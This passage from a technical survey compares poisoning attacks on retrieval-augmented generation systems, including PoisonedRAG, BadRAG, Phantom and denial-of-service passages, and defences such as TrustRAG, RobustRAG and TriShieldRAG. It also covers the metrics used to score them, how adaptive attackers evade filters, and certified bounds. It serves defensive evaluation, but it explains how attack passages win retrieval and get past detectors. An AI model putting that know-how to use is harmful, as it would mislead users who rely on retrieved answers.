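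Multiplying the rates describes the system that the tester measured, but it may not predict what happens after a change, because one component can alter another's rate. Dahal and Xiong sorted their HotpotQA queries by how much of the annotated evidence remained in the top five after they had planted one attack passage per query:

| Annotated evidence in the top five | Queries | Answers containing the target | Rate |
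|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Some | 57 | 31 | 54% |
| None | 22 | 19 | 86% |

The generator was the same throughout. A retriever that returned more of the evidence would probably lower both its own rate and the generator's, so multiplying by the old generator rate would underestimate the benefit. The groups are small and the queries without evidence may be harder in other ways, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction.

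### Answers the system would have given anyway

The chain works only if the attack really changed those 45 answers, which the tester can check against the clean run.

In the same HotpotQA experiment, 60 answers contained the target string under attack, but matching the two runs query by query shows that only 46 of these were new. Seventeen clean answers also contained the target, and subtracting them from the 60 would give 43. That count is too low because three of the 17 queries no longer produced the target once the attack passages were added. On NQ, 62 of the 64 successes were new.

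Zhang and colleagues removed such queries before the test, but they appear to have screened them only with RSB's default retriever, Contriever. Their appendix shows how changing a component afterwards can distort the results. With another retriever, ANCE, the trigger-based attack BadRAG had an ASR of 35% on NQ but a retrieval F1 of 0.00, so practically no attack passage reached the generator. Phantom, a different attack, had exactly the same ASR, F1 and accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the system with ANCE refuses about 35% of these questions even without an attack, and those refusals were counted as attack successes.

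Every configuration therefore needs its own clean run on the same queries. Labelling the affected queries is better than dropping them, because the dropped queries would differ between configurations and the systems would no longer be compared on the same set.

### Scores for the retriever and the filter

Precision, recall and F1 for attack passages measure how well an attack gets its passages into the retriever's results. If the attacker plants three passages and two of them enter the top five, precision is 2/5 = 0.40, recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.50. High values are bad for the operator, unlike in ordinary search tests. None of the three metrics measures whether the retriever also found the correct evidence.

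Liang and colleagues include that evidence in a score they call retrieval accuracy (RA):

RA = (Recall(golden) + 1 − Recall(attack)) / 2

A higher value should mean a safer and more useful retriever. But a single average can hide very different behaviour:

| What the retriever returns | Recall(golden) | Recall(attack) | RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 golden passages, none of the 3 attack passages | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
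| 4 of 8 golden, 2 of 3 attack | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| All of both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A retriever that returns nothing gets the same combined score as one that returns all of the evidence and the attack text, and a higher score than one that returns the attack text and only half of the evidence. A benchmark should therefore always report recall of the evidence and recall of the attack text separately.

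RA also depends on how many passages each record contains, so it isn't comparable between attack types. A top-two list with one golden passage and one attack passage gets an RA of 0.25 on a SafeRAG conflict record, which has two golden passages, but only 0.06 on a DoS record, which has eight. Even a perfect top-two list scores at most 0.63 on DoS, because only two of the eight golden passages fit.

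One of SafeRAG's findings is hard to interpret without the separate recalls. Liang and colleagues found that RA was higher when they injected noise late than when they added it to the knowledge base. They attribute this to the retriever missing about half of the noise in the knowledge base. But missing an attack passage raises RA, so this should make RA higher for noise added to the knowledge base, the opposite of what they found.

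A filter also needs two scores, because one that deleted every document would remove all the attacks but also all the benign documents. *GuardRAG* reports the share of retrieved attack documents that the filter removed and the share of retrieved benign documents that it removed by mistake, alongside the ASR and accuracy. In the 100-query example, the filter removed 20 of the 80 attack passages it received, or 25%. Testers should count golden passages separately from other benign ones, because losing a passage that wouldn't have helped answer the query doesn't make the answer worse.

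These filter scores don't suit a compressor, which rewrites the passages instead of keeping or dropping them. A tester or an LLM judge has to read the compressor's summary and check separately whether the false claim is still there and whether the correct facts are.

### SafeRAG's 14 components

Liang and colleagues tested four retrievers, two filters and eight generators. DPR, the simplest embedding-based retriever, compares query and passage vectors. BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The hybrid retriever combines both methods, and the fourth adds a reranker to the hybrid.

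The hybrid retriever with a reranker held up best against silver noise, followed by the plain hybrid, BM25 and DPR. But it was also the most vulnerable to conflicts, so the noise results alone are not enough to choose a retriever. DPR was the most vulnerable to DoS, and the four barely differed on soft ads.

Some of this follows from how Liang and colleagues wrote the attacks. Silver noise restates the proposition whose vector is closest to the question's, so a retriever that relies only on vectors is likely to return it. A conflict passage is a golden passage with a detail changed, so a reranker that is good at identifying relevant text is unlikely to rank it lower.

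The filter based on natural language inference (NLI), which checks whether a passage supports an answer, made little difference to soft ads and DoS. The other filter, the compressor SKR, helped against both because its summaries tended to leave out the promotion or the warning. But SKR made answers worse under silver noise, where it cut details needed for a full answer, and under conflicts, where it cut the details that distinguished the two versions.

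The compressor discards detail, which explains both the good and the bad results. SafeRAG's multiple-choice score penalises omissions, so the compressor might have lowered the score even without an attack. A tester therefore also needs a run with the compressor on and no attack.

Liang and colleagues reported the generators' results separately for each attack. The ASRs below are keyword-based, and the noise column gives the multiple-choice score, where higher is better.

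| Generator | Silver noise, F1(avg) | Conflict, ASR | Soft ad, ASR | DoS, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.10 | 31% | 62% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.11 | 28% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 34% | 71% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 32% | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.10 | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.10 | 35% | 62% | 71% |
| Baichuan 13B | 0.07 | 13% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 0.08 | 45% | 73% | 0% |

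Liang and colleagues conclude that the lighter models are safer than DeepSeek and the GPT models, possibly because stronger models are more sensitive to these attacks. Baichuan 13B fits this conclusion, with the lowest ASR on conflicts and soft ads and a tie for the lowest on DoS. But ChatGLM 6B, which is even smaller, had the highest ASR on conflicts and soft ads, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

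The DoS column may partly measure how well each model follows instructions, since a weak model may fail to obey the planted warning. Such a model might also ignore the operator's instructions, so its apparent resistance to the attack would be a poor reason to prefer it. A tester could check this by adding a harmless formatting instruction to the operator's prompt and counting how often each model obeys it.

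All eight generators date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced most of them several times, so the table is not suitable for choosing a model today. It does show that a generator's vulnerability depends on the attack.

### RSB's tests of generators and retrievers

Zhang and colleagues used NQ to test ten generators, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. The newest of the ten came out in spring 2025. All were substantially vulnerable, but Claude resisted attacks clearly better than the others, especially targeted poisoning.

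A smaller experiment in the appendix is more informative about method. Zhang and colleagues varied the system's generator together with the model that drafts PoisonedRAG's false accounts, and measured the ASR of the black-box attack for each pair:

| Drafting model | GPT-4o-mini as generator | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73% | 72% | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
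| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 84% | 81% | 84% |

For any given drafting model, changing the generator moved the ASR by at most 10 percentage points. But with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, switching the drafting model from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 raised the ASR from 62% to 84%. RSB's standard figure of 62% for this attack is therefore partly a result of weak drafts. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini often ran out of attempts before it produced a draft that worked. A benchmark that uses an old drafting model can underestimate how vulnerable a new generator is.

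The retrieval F1 stayed the same along each row, at 0.98, 0.92 and 0.93 from top to bottom. A tester should expect this, since the generator can't affect which passages the retriever returns, and checking for it is an easy way to confirm that nothing else changed. GPT-4.1's passages succeeded more often than GPT-4.1-mini's even though the retriever returned them slightly less often, so the gain must have come from what the generator did with them.

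Zhang and colleagues tested three embedding-based retrievers, namely Contriever, a version of it trained further on MS MARCO (Contriever-MS), and ANCE. They concluded that all of them were vulnerable. On the original NQ collection the choice indeed made little difference, but it made a large one on the medium expansion, which adds correct texts for each query:

| Attack | Collection | Contriever | Contriever-MS | ANCE |
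|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Original | 63% | 66% | 67% |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | Medium | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| Injected instruction | Original | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected instruction | Medium | 18% | 50% | 49% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | Original | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | Medium | 15% | 66% | 13% |

The original collection had few correct texts that could rank in the top five, so each retriever returned nearly all the attack passages. The retrievers' results diverged once the collection contained many correct texts. For CorruptRAG-AS on the medium expansion, retrieval F1 was 0.54 with Contriever-MS, 0.07 with Contriever and 0.08 with ANCE. Comparing retrievers is therefore most informative on a collection where attack passages must compete with many correct texts.

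The similarity measure changed some results even more. Zhang and colleagues compared cosine similarity with the dot product, which for a query vector **q** and a passage vector **p** is:

**q** · **p** = ‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖ cos(**q**, **p**)

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the passage's vector, but the dot product also depends on its length, so an attacker who can tune the text can also gain by making the vector longer. On the original NQ collection, switching to the dot product raised BadRAG's ASR from 35% to 81% and Phantom's from 0% to 97%. It hardly affected attacks that copy the query into the passage, such as black-box PoisonedRAG, which went from 61% to 63%. Phantom's complete failure in RSB's main results therefore depended on the choice of similarity function.

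The effect of *k* also depends on the rest of the system. On the original NQ collection, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks worked about equally well at every value they tried, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded collections, a larger *k* brought in more attack passages but also more correct texts, so most attacks did not become more successful. CorruptRAG was an exception on the medium expansion, where it became more effective as *k* grew.

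In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, the effect of increasing *k* also depended on the number of attack passages per query. With one attack passage, 60 answers contained the target at *k* = 5 and 59 at *k* = 10. With five, the number fell from 96 to 78. The attack passages had filled every retrieved list at *k* = 5, and doubling *k* probably left room for other evidence.

### Which passages an answer depends on

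Stage rates show where attacks stop, but not which passages caused the successful ones. Dahal and Xiong tested this by removing passages and running the generator again. They kept the remaining passages in the same order and retrieved no replacements, so that nothing else changed.

The two main controls are removing all the attack passages, which shows whether the attack was necessary for the answer, and keeping one attack passage at a time, which shows whether a single passage is sufficient. On HotpotQA, a single passage was sufficient in 57 of the 60 successful attacks with one passage planted per query, and in all 96 with five. On NQ, the figures were 60 of 64 with one and 91 of 92 with five. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger generator, gave nearly the same results on HotpotQA, at 54 of 57 with one and 95 of 95 with five.

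These figures are weaker evidence that the attack passages were necessary. Of the 60 HotpotQA successes, 46 were new, and removing the attack passages eliminated the target answer in 45 of those. The other 15 of the 60 provide no good evidence that the attack caused the answer. Reporting only the 57 would overstate the effect of the attack passages.

The high sufficiency rate is also partly due to the attack's design. PoisonedRAG's attacker has already tested each draft on its own, so few successful passages are likely to depend on others.

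To look for attacks that do need help from legitimate passages, Dahal and Xiong designed a test they call split knowledge. The attacker plants a passage meant to produce the target answer only when the generator combines it with a legitimate passage already in the collection. In an invented example, a genuine passage says that Ellenford library keeps the same hours as the town hall, and the attacker plants a false closing time for the town hall. Neither passage gives a closing time for the library, but together they imply a wrong one. The planted passage would be hard to catch because it doesn't mention the library.

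Each case needs four runs, with the other retrieved passages kept fixed:

| Legitimate passage | Attack passage | Result required for a strict case |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Target answer |
| Present | Removed | No target answer |
| Removed | Present | No target answer |
| Removed | Removed | No target answer |

Among 311 candidates from HotpotQA, 27 answers contained the target, and only seven met all four requirements. In 17 of the 27, an attack passage was enough by itself to produce the target, which the design was meant to prevent. Without the removal runs, a paper could have reported all 27 as successful split-knowledge attacks.

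Retrieval partly explains the low count. Both passages reached the top five for only 149 of the 311 candidates, so the generator could not combine them in the other 162. Even among those 149, the seven strict cases make up less than 5%. The number of strict cases fell to two with another embedding model, BGE, and to zero with Llama 3.1 70B as the generator. Split knowledge therefore looks like a minor risk for the systems tested. A builder could measure how much of the difficulty comes from retrieval by putting both passages directly into the generator's context.

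Removing a passage also shortens the context, which can change the answer by itself. Removing a randomly chosen benign passage from the same query's context gives a baseline for this effect. The controls take little extra computation because the tester doesn't have to repeat retrieval. With *m* attack passages in the context, the two main controls require generating *m* + 1 more answers.

### One component at a time or every combination

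SafeRAG starts from a default system and changes one component at a time, using four retrievers, three filter settings (including no filter) and eight generators. This requires 13 configurations, one for the default system and one for each of the three other retrievers, two other filter settings and seven other generators. Testing every combination would require 4 × 3 × 8 = 96. With 100 questions and four attack types, the 13 configurations produce 5,200 answers per injection point, compared with 38,400 for all 96, excluding clean runs.

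Changing one component at a time takes fewer tests, but it assumes that a component has much the same effect whatever surrounds it. RSB's retriever results show that this assumption can fail badly. On the original NQ collection, Contriever-MS and ANCE both had an ASR of 99% for CorruptRAG-AS, but on the medium expansion their ASRs were 66% and 13%, respectively. A tester who compared retrievers only on the original collection, and measured the effect of added evidence only with Contriever, would have no reason to prefer either retriever.

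In a SafeRAG-style test, the one-at-a-time design would miss several plausible interactions of this kind:

- **Retriever and filter.** A compressor may do little harm after a retriever that returns varied passages, and much more after one that returns six versions of the same fact.
- **Filter and generator.** Removing a planted warning helps a generator that would have obeyed it, but does nothing for one that ignores such warnings. Judging the compressor with DeepSeek, whose DoS rate was 83%, makes it look more valuable than judging it with Baichuan 13B would.
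- **Retriever and generator.** If a retriever returns both versions of a disputed fact, the result depends on whether the generator can tell which is right. A retriever that returns only the false version gives every generator the same problem.

A tester can cover most of these without running the full grid. Testing every pair of components, with the third left at its default, takes 54 configurations. If the interaction between retriever and generator seems least important, 33 are enough for the other two pairs. Neither design can detect an effect that appears only when all three components differ from the default, so the tester should include the system the operator plans to use, even if the design leaves it out.

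Storing the intermediate outputs saves more work. The retrieved lists depend only on the retriever, so four sets of lists are enough for all 96 combinations, and the filter has to run only once on each set per filter setting. Most of the work is generating the final answers. A tester can reduce it by running all 96 combinations on a small sample of queries, then using the full query set only for the combinations whose results differ.

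## Comparing defences, including against attackers who adapt

A tester can measure a defence by running the same queries with it switched on and off. Published comparisons often report only how far the attack success rate (ASR) falls. They leave out how the defence affects queries that nobody attacked and how well it works once attackers know about it.

### How the defences work

Detection methods try to recognise attack passages and remove them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so garbled or odd writing gets a high value. A perplexity filter drops passages above a threshold. A norm filter drops passages with unusually long embedding vectors, which can rank higher in dot-product retrieval.

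An attack passage may have neither property. *TriShieldRAG* points out that Zou and colleagues' own perplexity test had an AUC of only 0.25 on NQ. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack passage looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC of 0.25 means the attack passages usually read more naturally than the genuine ones.

Some defences change the query or the prompt instead. Paraphrasing rewords the user's query before retrieval. InstructRAG tells the generator to explain how the passages support its answer, and to rely on its own knowledge if they are useless or harmful. With AstuteRAG, the generator writes down what it already knows, merges this with the retrieved passages, then answers from the result. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG therefore depend on what the model learned in training. They may correct a false claim about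 a famous film, but not a false staff policy, because the model has no knowledge to check it against.

RobustRAG, presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In the paper's example, six passages form three groups, so one malicious passage can corrupt only one of the three answers. Software then counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes the final response from the frequent keywords without seeing any passages. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one corrupted group can shift the total by only a limited amount.

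TrustRAG's filter sorts the retrieved passages into clusters and removes those that look like an attack. The model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. *ShieldRAG* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the retriever, training it to rank passages for safety as well as relevance using a larger model's assessments of what is unsafe.

### RSB's results on Natural Questions

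Zhang and colleagues tested seven of these defences against all 13 of RSB's attacks. The table gives the ASR followed by accuracy, both in per cent, for five of the attacks.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | CorruptRAG-AK | JamInject | AgentPoison | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 27 | 88 / 4 | 85 / 15 | 99 / 1 | 0 / 99 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 / 27 | 89 / 4 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 0 | 4 / 96 |
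| Norm filter | 61 / 27 | 89 / 4 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 0 | 3 / 96 |
| Paraphrasing | 62 / 25 | 83 / 4 | 88 / 11 | 48 / 44 | 30 / 69 |
| InstructRAG | 57 / 39 | 62 / 37 | 7 / 79 | 4 / 71 | 0 / 98 |
| AstuteRAG | 58 / 39 | 69 / 23 | 8 / 78 | 8 / 67 | 0 / 95 |
| RobustRAG | 31 / 43 | 26 / 46 | 53 / 42 | 49 / 40 | 14 / 84 |
| TrustRAG | 5 / 68 | 4 / 70 | 1 / 75 | 2 / 67 | 0 / 82 |

The two detection filters had almost no effect on NQ. Perplexity filtering did better on HotpotQA against attacks that optimise their text token by token, cutting BadRAG's ASR from 30% to 1% and AgentPoison's from 100% to 57%. The norm filter could help little because RSB retrieves by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

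InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped most DoS attacks but few targeted ones. A DoS passage provokes a refusal without offering a competing answer, so a model that knows the answer can still give it. Targeted attacks supply a plausible false account, which is harder for the model to dismiss.

RobustRAG's results in RSB come from conditions it was not built for. Attack passages can fill the whole top-five list, and separating the passages can't protect an answer when nearly all of them are malicious. In RobustRAG's original evaluation, Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one malicious passage among ten, and report that the ASR fell from over 90% to about 10%.

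TrustRAG has the lowest ASR in nearly every column, but the accuracy figures suggest that this is because the retrieved documents barely influence its answers, so the choice of attack makes little difference. Its logs show that the filter often removed every retrieved passage, even when all of them were genuine, leaving the model to answer from memory. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG's accuracy stayed between 54% and 63% under all 13 attacks, while the undefended system scored at least 92% on the same questions without an attack.

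TrustRAG could therefore do much worse on private or recent documents, where the model can't rely on what it learned in training. A benchmark can check this by also testing the generator on every question without documents. If a defended system is no more accurate than the generator alone, the defence has removed the benefit of retrieval along with the attack.

Phantom's ASR rises from 0% to 30% with paraphrasing, but the attack may not be the cause. Without a defence, the retriever returned none of Phantom's passages, so the rewording alone may have made the system refuse more often, as the switch to ANCE seems to have done. A run with paraphrasing but no attack would settle the question.

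### Four matched conditions

Dahal and Xiong include that clean run in their protocol. They generate four answers to each query, with the same target answer, generator and decoding settings. An answer is positive if it meets the chosen success criterion, such as containing the target string, and each *r* below is the share of positive answers.

| Knowledge base | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
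| Clean | r_c0 | r_c1 |
| Poisoned | r_p0 | r_p1 |

Matching the poisoned answers query by query gives two further quantities. Prevention *P* is the share of all queries on which the defence turns a positive answer into a negative one. Introduction *J* is the share on which it turns a negative answer into a positive one. The net reduction is:

N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1

The clean-target change *H* measures whether the defence makes the attacker's answer more common when there is no attack:

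H = r_c1 − r_c0

Finally, the contrast Γ compares how much poisoning raises the positive rate without the defence and with it:

Γ = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1) = N + H

TrustRAG on HotpotQA, with one attack passage per query, shows why Γ can mislead. Under string matching, the defence removed the target from 20 of 100 poisoned answers and introduced it into 20 others, so P = 20, J = 20 and N = 0. Counting only the prevented attacks would suggest that the defence stopped 20 of 60, or a third.

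On the clean knowledge base, the defence raised the number of answers containing the target from 17 to 29, so H = 12. Poisoning raised the count by 43 without the defence (from 17 to 60) and by 31 with it (from 29 to 60). The contrast is therefore 12, but this apparent improvement comes entirely from the worse clean result, since the count under attack was 60 in both cases.

The other HotpotQA results show that Γ can err in the opposite direction too:

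| Defence | Attack passages per query | Clean positives | Poisoned positives | N | H | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 1 | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 17 → 29 | 96 → 32 | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| KeywordAgg | 1 | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| KeywordAgg | 5 | 17 → 7 | 96 → 91 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Added instruction | 1 | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| Added instruction | 5 | 17 → 4 | 96 → 94 | 2 | −13 | −11 |

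With one attack passage, KeywordAgg left the poisoned count unchanged and lowered the clean count, but its Γ is −10, which makes the defence look harmful. Γ is best left out of rankings and reported only alongside N, H and the rates.

All these quantities depend on the success criterion. Many of TrustRAG's answers mention the target only to question it, and its N for one attack passage is 24 instead of 0 under the judge's endorsement labels. A tester can apply the same formulas to both sets of labels.

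Defences can also introduce failures under other attacks. In the split-knowledge test, where the attacker's passage was meant to work only together with a genuine one, TrustRAG removed the attacker's target from 10 answers but introduced it into 20, so the number of answers containing it rose from 27 to 37 of 311.

The protocol reuses the same undefended answers for every defence, which reduces the number of runs. Testing three defences at two budgets requires 12 sets of answers, or 1,200 answers for 100 queries.

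### The cost to clean answers

H counts only the attacker's answer, so a defence can have an H of zero and still make clean answers vague or wrong, or cause refusals. Testers also need to measure correctness on a clean knowledge base.

RSB contains a rough version of this test. Phantom's passages were never retrieved on NQ, so its column in the NQ table effectively shows accuracy without an attack, on questions that contain a trigger. Accuracy was 99% without a defence, 98% with InstructRAG, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG. On HotpotQA, where Phantom's passages weren't retrieved either, TrustRAG reduced accuracy from 97% to 59%.

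Dahal and Xiong asked 200 separate clean questions per dataset and had an LLM judge label the answers. The judge could not decide in many cases:

| Dataset | Defence | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Possible number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 87 | 33 | 80 | 87 to 167 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 29 | 24 | 147 | 29 to 176 |
| NQ | None | 92 | 42 | 66 | 92 to 158 |
| NQ | TrustRAG | 45 | 16 | 139 | 45 to 184 |

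The last column gives a range, counting the uncertain answers first as wrong and then as correct. The ranges overlap too much to tell from these labels whether TrustRAG made clean answers better or worse. Dropping the uncertain answers would be a mistake because, on NQ, TrustRAG would then have an accuracy of 74% and the undefended system 69%, but the 74% would be based on only 61 of 200 answers.

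Exact matching against a short reference answer doesn't solve this either, because it marks most long explanations as wrong. A tester could ask every system to end with a short final answer and score that answer separately, or have people label the uncertain cases. Until someone does this, we won't know how much accuracy TrustRAG loses in this experiment when there is no attack.

Some defences also take much more computation. With ten separate passages, RobustRAG generates ten answers and then a final one, while an ordinary system generates only one. *TriShieldRAG* uses three models and may query each of them twice.

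### Why the poison budget has to vary

A defence can stop nearly every attack at one budget and none at another. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that examine the retrieved list before the generator reads it. Two of them use the retrieval scores: one checks for a large gap and the other for a wide spread. If a detector flags a list, the system declines to answer.

They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 1% of 500 clean queries, and kept that threshold fixed for every budget. The table shows how many successful attacks each detector intercepted, with success judged by string matching.

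| Dataset | Attack passages per query | Score gap | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| NQ | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| NQ | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

When a single attack passage copies the query, it scores far above the genuine passages around it. Five such passages make a stronger attack, but they fill the list with similarly high scores, so the gap disappears and the list looks more normal to these detectors.

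None of the six detectors that Dahal and Xiong tried caught more than 4 of the 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 20% of clean queries. Detection also collapsed with another generator, with cosine similarity, and when genuine and attack passages had the same length limit.

A third detector flags a list if its lowest score is unusually low. With five attack passages, it ranked every poisoned list as less suspicious than every clean one, for an AUC of 0.000. Reversing the rule would have separated them perfectly, but Dahal and Xiong kept the original rule because reversing it after seeing the results would have tuned the detector to the attack. A test of the reversed rule needs new queries and should also vary the number of attack passages.

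TrustRAG shows the opposite pattern under string matching, with a net reduction of 0 at one attack passage and 64 at five, probably because its clustering finds a group of similar passages more easily than a single one. A benchmark that used only one budget could therefore rank either the score detectors or TrustRAG higher, depending on the budget.

When a detector makes the system refuse to answer, it stops a targeted attack but gives a DoS attacker the outcome they want. A tester should therefore count these refusals as successful DoS attacks.

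### A defence against an attacker who knows it

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack in response. *TriShieldRAG* is an unusually clear example because it reports how badly its own defence failed against such an attacker.

The defence has three layers. An ingest screen scores each document for suspicious features before it enters the knowledge base. A trust score then ranks the retrieved passages, and the system drops those below 0.35:

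trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is a rating of the source, consistency measures how many words the passage shares with the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's score. Finally, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 read the surviving passages and vote. If no two models agree, the system removes the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and takes one more vote.

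The test used five of PoisonedRAG's published attack texts per query and retrieved the top five documents. The adaptive attacker changed only the documents' formatting, keeping the text of the false accounts, and did not optimise anything or query the retriever. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over repeated runs.

| Dataset | Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
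| NQ | None | 79% | 56% |
| NQ | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

The ingest screen had provided nearly all the protection. It recognised the standard attack by a single surface feature, which gave every document a score of exactly 0.5, the blocking threshold. Once the attacker removed that feature, all 500 documents got through to the later layers, which had hardly been exposed to the attack in the standard test.

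*TriShieldRAG* concludes that the defence gives no measurable protection against the adaptive attacker, and that on NQ it does harm. The comparison within the adaptive column supports the first conclusion, but it ignores that an attacker facing no defence would use the standard attack, which succeeds on 79% of NQ queries. With the defence, the better of the two attacks succeeds on 62%. The defence therefore forces the attacker to use a weaker attack, although the benefit is only four percentage points on HotpotQA, and a more skilled attacker might remove it altogether.

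The evidence of harm is weaker. The six-point increase on NQ was stable over repeated runs, but these all used the same 100 questions, and HotpotQA showed no such increase. The undefended baseline also used one model as its generator, while the defence used three. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Running the same panel without the other layers would show how much of the increase came from the choice of models.

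### Why the later layers failed together

The trust score and the panel vote depend on the same retrieved list, so an attack that dominates the list affects both. PoisonedRAG's passages for a query all support one claim and share much of their vocabulary. When the list contains enough of them, they look more consistent with it than genuine passages do.

*TriShieldRAG* measured this tipping point at 21% of the list on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, whereas counting passages would put it at half. In a top-five list, two attack passages are enough on NQ and HotpotQA, but MS MARCO takes three. MS MARCO's web snippets share much of their wording, so the attack passages stand out less as a group.

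The provenance rating should have helped, because the experiment labelled the attack documents as poisoned. This gave genuine passages from unlisted sources a trust advantage of 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18. A real system would not have this label, since the defence is meant to find the attack documents.

The experiment studied the panel by placing a chosen number of attack passages directly in a five-passage list. The last column shows the number of questions, out of 100, for which the second retrieval discarded a genuine passage.

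| Attack passages | ASR | Mean panel agreement | Genuine passage discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every passage was false. They come from different companies, but they read the same evidence, so their errors were not independent. High agreement shows that the passages are consistent with one another, and they are very consistent when all of them are poisoned.

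The failure is more simply explained by the models reading mostly false passages and relying on them. *TriShieldRAG* attributes much of it to the second retrieval discarding genuine passages, but by the paper's own counts this never happened with three or more attack passages. The discards are a problem on clean queries, where the models sometimes disagreed only because they phrased the same fact differently.

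### Designing an adaptive test

*TriShieldRAG* includes a check that other benchmarks could copy. Before reporting any results, the software scores every adapted document with the ingest screen and stops if any would be blocked. Without this check, a low ASR could result from the attacker's failure to adapt rather than the strength of the defence. If a defence is harder to evade, testers can report the share of adapted documents that got through instead of requiring all of them to pass.

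Rewriting the attack text doesn't necessarily make an attack adaptive, because the rewrite may not change the property that the defence measures. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests its filter, RAGuard-Defense, on passages paraphrased by GPT-4 and on others rewritten by people. Both tests are useful, but the tester should record the filter's score before and after the rewrite to check whether that property changed.

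A good starting point is to ask what each defence relies on and then test it where that assumption is weak:

| Defence | What it relies on | What an adaptive test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Attack text reads unnaturally | Fluent attack passages |
| Norm filter | Attack vectors are unusually long | Passages with vectors of ordinary length |
| Score detectors | Attack passages change the pattern of scores | Several poison budgets |
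| InstructRAG and AstuteRAG | The model already knows the answer | Private or recent facts |
| TrustRAG | Attack passages form a recognisable cluster | A single passage, and several independently written ones |
| RobustRAG | Most useful passages are genuine | Queries with little correct evidence |

The attacker in *TriShieldRAG* was weak and adapted only minimally, so the 62% they achieved could be well below the worst case. A benchmark should report what the attacker knew, what they could change and how many attempts they had. Otherwise, a low "adaptive ASR" may only mean that the attacker made little effort.

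### What a certified bound promises

Testing a defence against a finite set of attacks cannot show that it will resist a new one. Certification instead proves a limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do. Xiang and colleagues call a defended answer τ-robust if its quality score is at least τ for any content and ranking of up to k′ malicious passages. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a certificate with τ = 1 means that no such attack can make the answer wrong.

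The proof is possible because RobustRAG isolates the passages, answering from each one separately. Suppose there are ten passages and the attacker controls one. If seven of the other nine answers name Everest as the highest mountain, the malicious passage cannot reduce that count, and it can add only one to the count for Mount Fuji. This limits the possible final responses enough for software to work out the worst case.

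On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news, RobustRAG had a clean accuracy of 71% and a certified accuracy of 38%. The ordinary system scored 69% and 0%. No attack within the assumed budget could produce a wrong answer on the certified 38% of queries. RobustRAG answered roughly another 33% correctly when there was no attack, but with no guarantee that it would do so under attack. An attack might fail on many of those queries too, so 62% is only an upper bound on the ASR.

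The certificate depends on several conditions:

- **The budget.** A proof for one malicious passage among ten doesn't cover two. It promises nothing in RSB's setting, where attack passages can fill the whole list.
- **The evidence.** Useful genuine passages have to outnumber malicious ones. Most NQ queries in RSB had only one supporting passage in the top five, so even one attack passage would leave no majority.
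- **The queries.** The 38% describes the dataset that Xiang and colleagues tested. Another collection could have a much higher or lower share of certifiable queries.
- **The implementation.** The proof applies to the exact procedure analysed. KeywordAgg, which Dahal and Xiong adapted from RobustRAG, does not inherit it automatically.

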